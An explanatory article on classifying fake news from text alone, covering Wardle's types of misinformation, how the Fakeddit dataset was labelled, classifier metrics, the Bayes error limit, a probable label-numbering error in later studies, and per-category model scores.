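# Detecting fake news from text alone, and why satire and imposter articles are hard to classify

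## How a text-only classifier assigns a news item to a category

Fake news is false or misleading information presented as news, and fake news detection is the attempt to sort news items automatically by whether, and how, they mislead. A text-only classifier is a program that attempts this using only the words of a headline, post or article. It assigns each item one category from a fixed list, such as true, satire, misleading or imposter content. It has no access to the accompanying image, the publisher's name, links, readers' comments or outside evidence. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), lists spam filtering, language identification and authorship attribution among the other uses of text classification. News is difficult to classify from text alone because the right label depends on several properties of an item, some of which lie outside its words.

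People may call an item fake because its claims are false, because its author intends to deceive, or because it has an impersonated source, meaning a real or invented news outlet to which someone has falsely attributed the article. An item can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. In November 2026, a false story circulated that a plane missing for 13 years had been found in a cave in the Ozark Mountains. Lead Stories' *FAKE Story Says Plane Missing 13 Years Found In Ozark Cave* (2026) traced it to "Branson Area Breaking News", a Facebook page with the name of a news station and a satire notice in its bio. The claim was false and the outlet was not what its name suggested, but whether the owner meant to deceive anyone is debatable. Conversely, genuine material can be used to deceive. After the 2017 attack on Westminster Bridge in London, a Russian-run account posted a photograph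 of a Muslim woman on her phone and implied that she did not care about the victims. First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder* explains that the photograph was genuine but the framing was deceptive.

Misinformation is false content that someone passes on without knowing it is false, and disinformation is false content that someone knowingly creates or spreads. The same text can go from disinformation to misinformation when a person believes it and shares it to be helpful. MediaWell's *Defining “disinformation”*, a review of the research, calls intent notoriously difficult to determine and suggests that it may be best to discuss the two together.

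### Wardle's seven types

The categories in later datasets draw on a scheme by Claire Wardle, who led First Draft, an organisation that offered journalists and others training on misinformation. Wardle (2017) divided the field into seven types. In brief, with the outside knowledge that each one calls for:

| Type | What defines it | What a judge must know besides the words |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | No intent to harm, but able to fool | Whether the author expected readers to see the joke |
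| False connection | A headline, image or caption that the content does not support | The content itself, or the image |
| Misleading content | Selective use of information to frame an issue or a person | The full quotation, statistic or picture |
| False context | Genuine material with false circumstances attached | Where and when the material arose |
| Imposter content | Impersonation of a genuine source | Who really published it |
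| Manipulated content | Genuine information or imagery, altered to deceive | The original |
| Fabricated content | Entirely false, made to deceive and do harm | The facts, and the author's purpose |

The types sit on a scale that "loosely measures the intent to deceive", according to First Draft's *Fake news. It's complicated*, with satire at one end and fabrication at the other. In 2017, several people objected to including satire at all. In a later guide for First Draft, Wardle grants that good satire is a form of art but defends including it for two reasons. Some publishers use the satire label as cover, to dismiss any correction as a failure to get the joke. Satire also loses its connection to the original publisher when readers share it repeatedly, often as a screenshot, so later readers no longer recognise it as satire.

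According to the guide, misleading content is also hard to define. An engineer at a large technology company once asked Wardle to define "misleading", and Wardle could not give a definition that satisfied either of them. A program that flags such content would have to recognise a fragment of a quotation or statistic, find the full original, which is not in the text, and decide whether the omission changes the meaning.

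Fakeddit, a dataset of about a million Reddit posts, uses "true" and five of Wardle's types as its six categories. Its "imposter content" consists of posts by bots that imitate Reddit users, which is very different from a forged newspaper. The following example uses these six categories as the classifier's outputs.

### From a headline to a label

Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019), in *r/Fakeddit*, give this headline as an example of satire: "Man Lowers Carbon Footprint By Bringing Reusable Bags Every Time He Buys Gas". It comes from a forum for The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar (2021), in *Multimodal Fake News Detection*, trained three kinds of neural network to sort such headlines into Fakeddit's six categories by their text.

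The program first deletes punctuation, numbers and stopwords, which are very common words such as "by" and "he". It splits the remaining text into tokens, the units the network processes, and reduces each to its dictionary form. With a typical stopword list, this leaves eleven tokens from the headline: man, lower, carbon, footprint, bring, reusable, bag, every, time, buy, gas. Each word in the vocabulary has its own integer, so the program converts the headline to eleven integers in the original order. The network needs inputs of equal length, so the program adds four zeros to reach 15. It cuts off anything longer, which loses little here because fewer than 2% of the texts exceed that length.

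The integers only identify words, and their size has no meaning. An embedding layer replaces each integer with a vector of 300 numbers, which turns the headline into a matrix of 15 rows and 300 columns. The vectors can start out random or come from GloVe, a ready-made collection in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar tried both, and also compared keeping the vectors fixed with allowing them to change during training.

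What happens next depends on the network.

- A convolutional network (CNN) slides filters over the matrix, each covering two, three, four or five neighbouring tokens, so that a filter can come to respond to a phrase such as "lower carbon footprint". There are 50 filters of each width. The network keeps only the strongest response of each, which leaves 200 numbers, and two further layers turn these into six scores.
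- A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) goes through the tokens in order, once forwards and once backwards, and carries a running summary along. Each token thereby gets a description that reflects what stands before and after it. In this version a convolutional layer then condenses the descriptions into 240 numbers, from which the six scores follow.
- BERT is a much larger network, with 110 million parameters in the version here, that its makers had already trained on a great deal of general text. It has its own vocabulary and gives each token a vector that depends on the whole sentence, so that "gas" next to "buys" differs from "gas" next to "noble". One added layer converts a 768-number vector into six scores, and a short round of further training fits the whole network to the categories.

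All three end with six scores, one per category. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores z₁ to z₆ into six probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₆))

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a set of six scores. Attached to the Fakeddit categories, purely for illustration, their numbers look like this:

| Category | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
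|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.05 |
| Misleading content | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.09 |
| Manipulated content | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| False connection | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.10 |
| Satire | 3.2 | 24.53 | 0.74 |
| Imposter content | −1.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The exponentials add up to about 33.2, so the probability of satire is 24.53 divided by 33.2, or 0.74. The program picks the category with the highest probability and labels the headline satire. Because the exponential grows so fast, a category that scores two points higher than another is more than seven times as probable.

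Before training, the scores are close to arbitrary. Training needs a large set of items that already have labels, and a measure of how wrong the network is on each. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which for a single item is

L = −log p(correct label)

where log is the natural logarithm. If the dataset has the headline under satire, the loss is −log 0.74, or about 0.30. If the dataset has it under imposter content, to which the network gave only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A network that gave the correct label a probability of one would have no loss at all. The training algorithm averages the loss over many items, works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower that average, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it repeats.

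For a single item, training changes each score in proportion to the difference between the probability the network gave and the probability it should have given, which is one for the correct label and zero for the rest. If satire is the correct label, training raises the satire score in proportion to 0.26 and lowers every other score in proportion to its own probability. The calculation makes no reference to cars, carbon or The Onion, and its only standard of correctness is the dataset's label. If that label is wrong, training pushes the network towards the wrong answer just as hard.

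A common alternative now is to give a large language model the headline and a list of categories and ask for a label, with no special training. Jurafsky and Martin count this among the standard methods but warn that such models may be unable to explain their classifications. The model is also a text-only classifier as long as it receives only the words and has no search tool.

### Counting the errors

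To test a classifier, researchers run it on items that were not in its training data and compare the labels it assigns with the dataset's labels. They record the results in a confusion table. The invented example below has 100 items and, to keep it small, three categories. Rows give the correct label and columns give the label the classifier assigned.

| | Assigned: true | Assigned: satire | Assigned: imposter | Total |
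|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: true | 54 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Correct: satire | 8 | 21 | 1 | 30 |
| Correct: imposter | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 67 | 28 | 5 | 100 |

Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right. The classifier called 28 items satire and was right about 21, a precision of 0.75. Recall is the share of a category that the classifier finds: of 30 satirical items it found 21, a recall of 0.70. Either figure is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A classifier that called everything satire would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.30. The F1 score therefore combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

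F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For satire this gives 0.72. The classifier does better on true items, with a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.85. It does badly on imposter items, with a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.27.

There are two common ways to combine these scores into one number. A macro average is the mean over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Here the macro F1 is (0.85 + 0.72 + 0.27) / 3, or 0.61. A micro average pools all the decisions before calculating the score. When every item has exactly one correct label and the classifier assigns it exactly one label, micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, the share of items classified correctly. In this table, accuracy is 77 out of 100.

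The gap between the macro F1 of 0.61 and the accuracy of 0.77 comes from the ten imposter items. If the classifier had also labelled its two correctly identified imposter items as true, accuracy would have fallen only to 0.75, but macro F1 would have fallen to 0.52. A reader given a single figure for a fake news classifier therefore needs to know which average it is. Judging performance on one category requires that category's row and column in the confusion matrix.

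### The lowest error that any function of the text can reach

A better network or more training data would eliminate some of a text-only classifier's errors, but not all of them. Suppose the same paragraph appears on a satire site, where the correct label is satire, and on a hoax site, where the correct label is fabricated content. The classifier receives the same input both times, so it computes the same scores and assigns the same label, and at least one of the two answers is wrong.

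Some hoax sites do republish satirical stories. *How a disinformation network exploited satire* (Funke, 2020), written for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, examines more than 30 stories on a site called AJUAnews.com. Almost all were direct copies from America's Last Line of Defense, a network of sites whose owner, Christopher Blair, describes its invented stories as satire. Copyists often remove Blair's disclaimers. One story, about a huge Trump rally in Chicago that never took place, drew about 14,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook in its original form and nearly 200,000 as a copy. At least 104 sites appeared to have the same operator as AJUAnews, and many of them republished stories in the same way. PolitiFact's *Recycled parody* describes a 2017 case in which a different hoax site copied a story word for word from a different satire site.

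Under its *Satire Policy*, Lead Stories rates a story "False" if another site copies it from a satire publication and presents it as real, while the original can keep the rating "Satire". A publisher can appeal a rating by making it clearer that the content is fiction, for instance by adding a subtitle to the site's header. The correct label for a story can therefore change without any change to its text.

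Sometimes the text itself includes the words that identify an item as satire, but people can remove them before sharing it. Schenk (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Joke Meme About Owning Companies And Bank Accounts In China*, describes an image from Blair's Facebook page with the line "Nothing on this page is real" in the corner. At least one widely shared version had that line cut off. The line is an excellent clue for a classifier that receives the full text, but the remaining words would suit a hoax equally well.

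The argument also holds for texts that merely could have come from either kind of site, and it can be stated exactly in terms of probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that a satirical item has the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a hoax has it. Suppose that both classes are equally common. The classifier must give one answer for each text. Answering "satire" adds ½Q(x) to its total error, because that answer is wrong whenever the item is a hoax, and answering "hoax" adds ½P(x). The best possible rule chooses the answer that adds less error for each text, so the lowest possible error is half the sum of min(P(x), Q(x)) over all texts.

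That sum is the overlap of the two distributions. It has a counterpart, the total variation distance, which measures how far apart they are:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no text at all. The smaller of two numbers is always half their sum minus half their difference. Applied to every text and added up, this makes the overlap equal to 1 − TV, and Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, arrives at the result:

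lowest possible error = (1 − TV) / 2

When two classes are equally common, the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve is (1 − TV) / 2, where TV is the total variation distance between the classes' text distributions. Suppose satire sites publish headline A 60% of the time and headline B 40% of the time, while hoax sites publish B 40% of the time and headline C 60% of the time. TV is then ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the lowest error rate is (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2, or 20%. A classifier can label every A and C correctly, but B makes up 40% of all items and belongs to each class equally often, so any way of labelling B, including at random, gets half of those items wrong on average. The lowest error rate is 50% when TV is 0, which is no better than guessing, and falls to zero when TV is 1. If the classes are not equally common, the formula weights each class's distribution by its frequency.

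Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error, and Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, describe it as a bound "that no classifier can surpass". A bigger network or a longer training run can bring the error down towards this limit but not below it, because the limit depends on the input, and neither changes P or Q. For a headline that belongs to two categories equally often, a perfectly trained network gives each a probability of 0.5, since that minimises the average cross-entropy loss. Remembering where a story has appeared before does not help a language model if the story appeared on both sites.

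Changing the input can change the lowest possible error. Adding the publisher's name may distinguish two items with the same words, and it can't raise the lowest possible error because a classifier could always leave the name unused. For the same reason, removing part of the text can't lower it. Deleting punctuation and numbers, or cutting everything after the fifteenth token, may turn two different headlines into the same row of integers, so the network can't distinguish them. These errors come from the method, and a designer can avoid them by keeping the full text.

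Nobody knows the value of TV for real satire and real hoaxes, so the 20% is only an illustration. TV is a sum over every possible text, and researchers can only estimate it from samples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly is #P-hard, which means that no efficient method is known, even for simple, fully known distributions whose components are all independent.

The limit also affects some questions more than others. Copying a story from a satire site to a hoax site changes the intent behind it and often the source, but the claim is equally false on both sites. A model with enough knowledge of the world could in principle identify the Ozark plane story as false wherever it appeared, but the words may give no indication of whether a given copy was meant as a joke.

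## Where the category labels come from

Fakeddit labels each post by the Reddit forum in which it appeared, and researchers use these labels both to train classifiers and to test them. Nakamura and colleagues chose a set of forums and gave each one a label, such as satire or misleading, which every post in it inherited. This method, called distant supervision, makes it practical to label a million posts without judging each one, but the labels are only as accurate as the match between each forum and its category.

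### How Nakamura, Levy and Wang built Fakeddit

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each with its own theme and moderators. Users post a title, often with a link or an image, and other users comment and vote the post up or down. Nakamura and colleagues collected posts that 358,504 users made between March 2008 and October 2019. They kept the title, any image, the comments, and details such as the score and the name of the subreddit.

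To keep out posts that did not belong, the researchers relied first on moderators, who remove posts that break a forum's rules. They then dropped every post with a score below 1, assuming that users vote down anything off topic. Finally, they read ten random posts from each forum and discarded the whole forum if even one did not fit its theme.

These steps test whether a post suits its forum, not whether it is true. The moderators of a forum for mildly interesting photographs have no particular reason to investigate a caption, and users may vote for a post because they like it. The researchers used their own judgement in the last step, but ten posts are a small sample. If a share e of a forum's posts is off theme, the probability that ten random posts all pass is (1 − e)¹⁰. A forum with 10% of its posts off theme had a 35% chance of passing, and one with 5% had a 60% chance. In a master's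 thesis based on Fakeddit, *Automated Identification of Information Disorder in Social Media from Multimodal Data*, Kirchknopf (2020) stresses that nobody checked every sample by hand.

Twenty-two sources remained, from 21 forums, because photoshopbattles counts twice. On that forum, one user posts a photograph and others reply with edited versions. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the original posts true and the replies manipulated content.

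Each source has a two-way label (true or fake), a three-way label and a six-way label. The three-way label separates fake items with false text from fake items whose text is accurate, such as a direct quotation from a propaganda poster. For the six-way label, the researchers looked for forums to match Wardle's seven types but found none for false context or fabricated content. Fakeddit therefore has no category for entirely invented news stories written to deceive, which is what many people mean by fake news.

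The researchers also cleaned the titles by converting them to lower case, deleting all punctuation and numbers, and removing words that would give away the forum, such as "PsBattle" and "colorized". In savedyouaclick, where users post a clickbait headline followed by a vertical bar and the answer, they kept only the headline.

The released dataset has 1,063,106 items: 878,218 for training, 92,444 for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 92,444 for testing. The researchers held back another 92,444 for a competition, which brings the total to 1,155,550. The paper's counts of 527,049 true and 628,501 fake items add up to this larger total, but the paper lists the total as 1,063,106. About 64% of the released items have an image as well as text.

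Fakeddit uses a form of distant supervision in which the forum a post appeared in determines its label. The competition's organizers ask entrants not to look for the correct labels on the internet, since anyone who found the original post would see its forum and could work out the label.

### How well two people agreed on the categories

As a test of the labels, Nakamura and colleagues drew 150 items at random, each with text and an image, and two of the researchers independently sorted them into the six categories. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

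κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The paper does not give pₒ, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If both researchers used all six categories equally often, pₑ would be 1/6, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean that they agreed on 62% of the items. If they used the categories in about the same proportions as the whole dataset, pₑ would be about 0.31 and they would have agreed on 68%. Either way, two people who knew the scheme well and could see the images disagreed on roughly a third of the items. Nakamura and colleagues call this moderate agreement and add that some items may deserve more than one label, and that choosing a single category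 is difficult, especially for people outside journalism.

The figure measures agreement between the two researchers. It does not measure how often either of them chose the label that an item had inherited from its forum, which would have directly estimated the error rate in the labels.

A classifier can match Fakeddit's labels more often than two people agree on a label, because it can learn what is typical of posts in particular forums without applying the definitions of the categories.

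### What is in each category

| Category | Sources | What people post there |
|---|---|---|
| True | nottheonion, neutralnews, usanews, usnews, upliftingnews, pic, mildlyinteresting, photoshopbattles (original posts) | News stories, including real ones that sound like satire; photographs with captions |
| Satire | theonion, satire, waterfordwhispersnews, fakealbumcovers | Satirical headlines; covers for albums that do not exist |
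| Misleading content | propagandaposters, fakefacts, savedyouaclick | Historical posters; invented facts; clickbait headlines |
| False connection | misleadingthumbnails, confusing_perspective, pareidolia, fakehistoryporn | Optical illusions; objects that seem to have faces; pictures with joke historical captions |
| Imposter content | subredditsimulator, subsimulatorgpt2 | Posts by bots |
| Manipulated content | photoshopbattles (replies) | Edited photographs |

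The items are post titles, which average 8.27 words. Kirchknopf found that three-quarters of the titles in the training set have ten words or fewer. When a post links to a news article, the classifier gets the post's title but not the article, so it can't use quotations or a disclaimer from its text. A high score on Fakeddit is therefore not evidence that a program can assess a full article.

Many of the titles under "true" are not news. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, includes the titles "squirrel", "this baby wombat" and "this deflated clown". Such items are true in the sense that the photograph is genuine, but the words hardly make a claim that could be false. Some of the news under this label is also doubtful. According to one title, a local police department has received a surplus aircraft carrier from the Pentagon. This is almost certainly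 a joke that someone posted in one of the "true" forums, but a classifier that recognised the joke and labelled it anything other than true would be marked wrong.

The satire category combines two different kinds of text. Headlines from The Onion imitate news. The titles from fakealbumcovers, such as "peaches forgotten chores" and "alkahestus alkahestus", are the names of imaginary bands and records, and nothing in the words is satirical. Another title in the Hugging Face copy is a notice that the fakealbumcovers forum is looking for new moderators, which counts as satire because of where it appeared. It also contains the forum's name, so not all the revealing words were removed.

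The label "imposter content" is the furthest from its usual meaning, because the posts come from two bot forums and do not impersonate a source. Typical titles are "i have a burning question about my local vx community" and "kabobs and grilled potatoes with green onions and salad". A low score in this category shows that a classifier has trouble recognising bot-written titles, but does not measure how well it would detect a forged BBC article.

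The remaining categories depend heavily on images. Under false connection, one user says that a cactus looks like Ernie from Sesame Street, and another asks whether anyone else sees a face in a tree. Both are honest remarks about a photograph, but their two-way label is fake. Misleading content includes an accurate description of a painting by Pedro Américo about the abolition of slavery in Brazil. Titles under manipulated content are the comments that people wrote next to their edited pictures, such as "neville" or "winter thaw". A few are only parts of a web address, and three items in a sample of about 200 have the text "other discussions", which looks like part of Reddit's page layout.

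Some of these titles could have come from more than one forum. "Cat face" is labeled true, but it would fit equally well in pareidolia, the forum for faces in objects. Such titles add to the overlap described earlier, but this part of the overlap results from the choice of forums and is weak evidence of how similar real satire is to real deception.

Fakeddit's test items, like its training items, got their labels from the forums they were posted in, so accuracy measures how well a program guesses which group of forums a title came from. This is often the same as recognising satire or clickbait, but where the two differ, the answer that matches the forum is scored as correct.

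### A probable mix-up of label numbers

Fakeddit's files store the six categories as numbers from 0 to 5, and the documentation has no clear key to them. The original paper describes the categories in words without numbering them. The dataset's website lists "6_way_label" as the column entrants should use but does not explain its values, and a copy of the README file by Nakamura and colleagues has no key either. Later researchers have matched names to numbers in several ways, and at least some appear to have got it wrong.

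The conflict is visible in the class counts. *TriMFB* (Norabid, Jalil and Abd Rahim, 2026) tests a model that combines text and images on 20,000 items from Fakeddit. In its table, manipulated content is the rarest category, with 409 items. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar had found it to be one of the three largest categories, with imposter content the smallest and misleading content the second smallest. A small random sample can distort the proportions somewhat, but not enough to explain this difference.

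Kirchknopf's figures for the full dataset also disagree with those of Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar. The following table puts the class names and shares from Kirchknopf and from Norabid and colleagues next to the numbered names in the Hugging Face copy. Neither source gives class numbers with its shares, so the table matches them on the assumption that both listed the classes in numerical order.

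| Number | Name in the Hugging Face copy | Kirchknopf | Norabid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True, 46% | True, 40% |
| 1 | Satire | Satire, 5% | Satire, 6% |
| 2 | False connection | Misleading, 16% | Misleading, 19% |
| 3 | Imposter | Imposter, 3% | Manipulated, 2% |
| 4 | Manipulated | False connection, 27% | False connection, 29% |
| 5 | Misleading | Manipulated, 3% | Imposter, 4% |

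Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar reported that manipulated content and false connection are large categories, while misleading and imposter content are small. Both columns of percentages fit this pattern under the category names in the Hugging Face copy, but neither does under the names that Kirchknopf and Norabid and colleagues used.

The titles also support the Hugging Face key. Items labeled 2 include the cactus and the face in the tree, those labeled 3 read like bot output, and those labeled 5 include clickbait and a propaganda poster. The identifiers are stronger evidence. In the sample of about 200 items, every item labeled 4 has a seven-character identifier, and no other item does. Reddit numbers comments separately from posts, and manipulated content is the only category that consists of comments, so this pattern is expected if 4 stands for manipulated content. This evidence does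 not depend on the names that whoever prepared the copy gave to the numbers.

The original paper also provides indirect evidence. Nakamura and colleagues write that the replies from photoshopbattles contributed significantly to the 682,996 items with images. If manipulated content made up 3% of the released dataset, it would have about 32,000 items, less than 5% of the number with images. At 27%, it would have about 287,000, or 42%. The error rates support the same conclusion. With images available, the model by Nakamura and colleagues misclassified only 3.3% of manipulated content and 55.7% of imposter content, whereas the model by Norabid and colleagues did worst on what they call manipulated content.

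Kirchknopf's table has a second inconsistency. It gives 46% fake and 54% not fake for the two-way label, but 46% true for the six-way label. The counts by Nakamura and colleagues, with 54% fake, show that the two-way names are reversed in the table.

The Hugging Face key is therefore very probably correct, and the names in the other two tables are probably misplaced, although the documentation does not settle the question. Nakamura and colleagues recorded which forum each post came from, so a researcher with the complete files should be able to check this quickly by listing which forums occur with each number.

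If the inference is right, the improvement that Norabid and colleagues report for manipulated content actually concerns posts by bots. They report that their method raised the F1 score for this category from 0.21 to 0.29, and they present this as progress on subtly manipulated material.

The consequences are larger for Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, who compared ten language models on telling satire from fake news. They used 10,000 satirical titles and, as fake news, 5,000 titles each from labels 2 and 3. They describe these labels as misleading and manipulated content, and say they chose them because both are intentionally deceptive. In the Hugging Face key, however, the labels stand for false connection and imposter content. Unless Chhetri and colleagues renumbered the classes beforehand, their "fake news" consists of optical illusions, joke history captions and bot posts,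 hardly any of which people wrote to deceive. Their models may still have learned to separate the two groups very well, but the task would not be telling satire from fake news.

Researchers may renumber the classes in their own copy, so a different numbering is not always a mistake. *Multimodal Inverse Attention Network with Intrinsic Discriminant Feature Exploitation* (2025) uses 2 for misleading content, 3 for imposter content, 4 for false connection and 5 for manipulated content, which is the order of the definitions in the original paper. Its results show no sign of a mix-up, since the model did best on class 5, as one would expect for edited images.

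### Labels from publishers and from fact-checkers

Other datasets apply distant supervision to news outlets instead of forums. According to Nakamura and colleagues, NELA-GT-2018 has 713,000 articles from 194 outlets, each labelled according to assessments of the outlet that published it. Its advantages over Fakeddit are that the items are news articles and the sources are real publishers. But an unreliable outlet also publishes accurate stories, such as sports results, and these get the same label as its fabricated ones.

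The University of Washington's *Fact Checking* page describes a collection that includes 14,985 satirical articles from three publications, but 14,170 of them (95%) come from The Onion. The Onion's articles average 350 tokens, which gives a classifier far more text than a Fakeddit title does. However, a classifier trained on this collection may largely learn to recognize The Onion's style instead of satire in general. The collection's hoaxes come from only two websites.

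LIAR is a much smaller dataset of 12,836 mostly political statements from PolitiFact. Fact-checkers rated each statement individually on a six-point scale: true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false and "pants on fire". These labels describe the claim itself, so an accurate statement by an unreliable speaker can still be rated true. The drawback is that a journalist has to investigate every item. The scale also measures only accuracy and has no category for satire or impersonated sources, so LIAR can't replace Fakeddit for studying them.

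Better labels do not make the task easier for a text-only classifier, which cannot see the records, statistics and interviews the fact-checkers relied on. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar cite a neural network from 2021 that reached an accuracy of 39.5% on LIAR and 99.8% on ISOT, a dataset of true and fake articles from the news agency Reuters and the data-sharing site Kaggle. The gap is partly because ISOT has two categories and LIAR has six. It is probably also because a program can learn to recognise a Reuters article from its style, while a politician's false statistic may read like a correct one.

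## What classifiers score in each category

Text-only classifiers assign about three-quarters of Fakeddit's posts to the right category, but they do far better in some categories than in others. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar's best text-only model, BERT, found 86% of the true posts, 53% of the satire and only 28% of the imposter content.

### Scores from the title alone

Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar trained the CNN and the BiLSTM with random, fixed GloVe and adjustable GloVe vectors, which makes three versions of each. They used the validation set to decide when to stop training these networks, and they trained BERT for two passes through the data. For comparison they added a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network, and a CNN that receives the image along with the title. These are the F1 scores, with a range where there were three versions:

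| Category | CNN | BiLSTM | BERT | CNN with title and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.79–0.80 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Manipulated content | 0.79–0.80 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Misleading content | 0.61–0.65 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| False connection | 0.57–0.62 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Satire | 0.37–0.48 | 0.35–0.50 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Imposter content | 0.13–0.26 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
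| Accuracy, all categories | 0.72–0.74 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The support vector machine had an accuracy of 0.72, the same as the CNN and the BiLSTM with random vectors. The neural networks were more accurate only when they started from vectors or a model already trained on other text. Accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.75 with GloVe vectors and 0.78 with BERT.

This outside training helped some categories much more than others. From the CNN with random vectors to BERT, F1 rose by 4 points each for true posts and manipulated content, 11 for false connection, 12 for misleading content, 24 for satire and 25 for imposter content. One plausible reason is that recognising a joke or a bot's odd phrasing requires knowing how people normally use words, which is hard to learn from Fakeddit's short titles alone. But low scores also have more room to rise, and BERT is a much larger network with a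 different vocabulary, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar also report averages over the five fake categories, leaving out true posts. Micro precision and micro recall can then differ, because a fake post that the classifier labels true lowers recall but not precision. For the CNN with random vectors they print a micro precision of 0.73, a micro recall of 0.62 and a micro F1 of 0.57. The last figure must be a misprint, since a harmonic mean always lies between the two numbers it combines. The correct value is

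2 × 0.73 × 0.62 / (0.73 + 0.62) = 0.67

The BiLSTM with random vectors scores one point below the corresponding CNN, and its F1 for imposter content is 0.14 against the CNN's 0.13. Because of the misprint, Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar write that the BiLSTM, at 0.66, beats the CNN by nine points, and they suggest that better scores on imposter content may be the reason.

The CNN's precision is higher than its recall because it labels fake posts true more often than it labels true posts fake. BERT has the same tendency, but its gap is much smaller, with a micro precision of 0.76 and a micro recall of 0.73.

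The CNN with random vectors hardly ever used the imposter label. It found 7% of the imposter (bot) posts, with a precision of 0.72. For every 100 imposter posts in the test data, it labelled about ten posts as imposter content, and seven of those labels were correct. Using fixed GloVe vectors tripled recall to 21% but cut precision to 0.35, so for every 21 imposter posts the CNN found, it wrongly labelled 39 others. BERT found 28 of every 100 imposter posts, with about 18 false alarms. Removing imposter posts with BERT would therefore miss almost three-quarters of them, and more than a third of the posts removed would belong to other categories.

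The preprocessing may have made bots harder to recognise. One bot-written title in Fakeddit reads "bear experiences getting hit in the cinema rule, your child again". It is odd mostly because of how the words fit together. Preprocessing reduces it to roughly "bear experience get hit cinema rule child", and a human-written title can look just as disjointed after the same treatment. The titles for BERT went through similar steps, although BERT was originally trained on ordinary sentences. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar did not report results with the stopwords kept, so the size of this effect is unknown.

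BERT scored 0.83 on manipulated content, even though these posts are fake because someone edited the picture, and BERT never received the pictures. All of the posts are replies from photoshopbattles, and BERT has probably learned to recognise how people caption their pictures there. That would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what makes an item true, false or satirical. It wouldn't help BERT detect a doctored photograph posted elsewhere with an ordinary news caption.

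Much the same applies to false connection, where BERT scored 0.68 without being able to compare text and image. A title that mentions a face in a tree, for example, shows which forum it came from.

Misleading content scored 12 points higher than satire, even though it is the smaller category and classifiers tend to do better on larger ones. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar suggest that deliberate manipulation is easier to identify than humour. A simpler explanation is that clickbait headlines and descriptions of propaganda posters have distinctive wording, while satirical headlines sound like real ones and made-up album titles can contain almost any words.

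Other text-only models have reached similar overall accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues got 0.768 with BERT and 0.767 with InferSent, an earlier network that converts a sentence into a vector. They left BERT unchanged and trained only a small network on its output. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar adjusted all of BERT and gained about one point. In *UNITE-FND*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) report 0.788 for RoBERTa-large, a bigger and more thoroughly trained successor to BERT. This is about two points higher than what Nakamura and colleagues got six years earlier. The comparison is rough because Nakamura and colleagues used only posts with images, and Mukherjee and Ghosh used a sample of 55,000 items, a small part of the full dataset. RoBERTa might have done better with more training data.

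A 2026 result gives more reason to think that text models have improved on the difficult categories. In *Interpreting Multimodal Fake News Detection Models*, Saad Eldien, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) used BERTweet, a relative of BERT originally trained on tweets. On a 20% sample of Fakeddit, it reached a macro F1 of 0.775 from the titles alone, compared with an average of 0.68 for BERT's six scores in the table above. Since a macro average gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, some of the gain probably comes from the rare ones, but Saad Eldien and colleagues do not break down the text-only result by category. They also kept stopwords and allowed up to 80 tokens, which gave the model more text to use.

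### What images add

Nakamura and colleagues tested the same posts with the title, the image and both. ResNet50, a network for recognising images, did best among the three image models they tried. The table gives accuracy on the test set for each of Fakeddit's three sets of labels:

| Input | Two-way | Three-way | Six-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title (BERT) | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.768 |
| Image (ResNet50) | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.755 |
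| Both | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.859 |

On Fakeddit, adding the image to the title raises accuracy by less than three points when the model only has to separate true from fake, but by nine when it has to choose among six categories. Images therefore mainly help to tell one kind of fake from another. However, when Nakamura and colleagues combined BERT with EfficientNet, their weakest image network, six-way accuracy fell to 0.727, below the score for the title alone.

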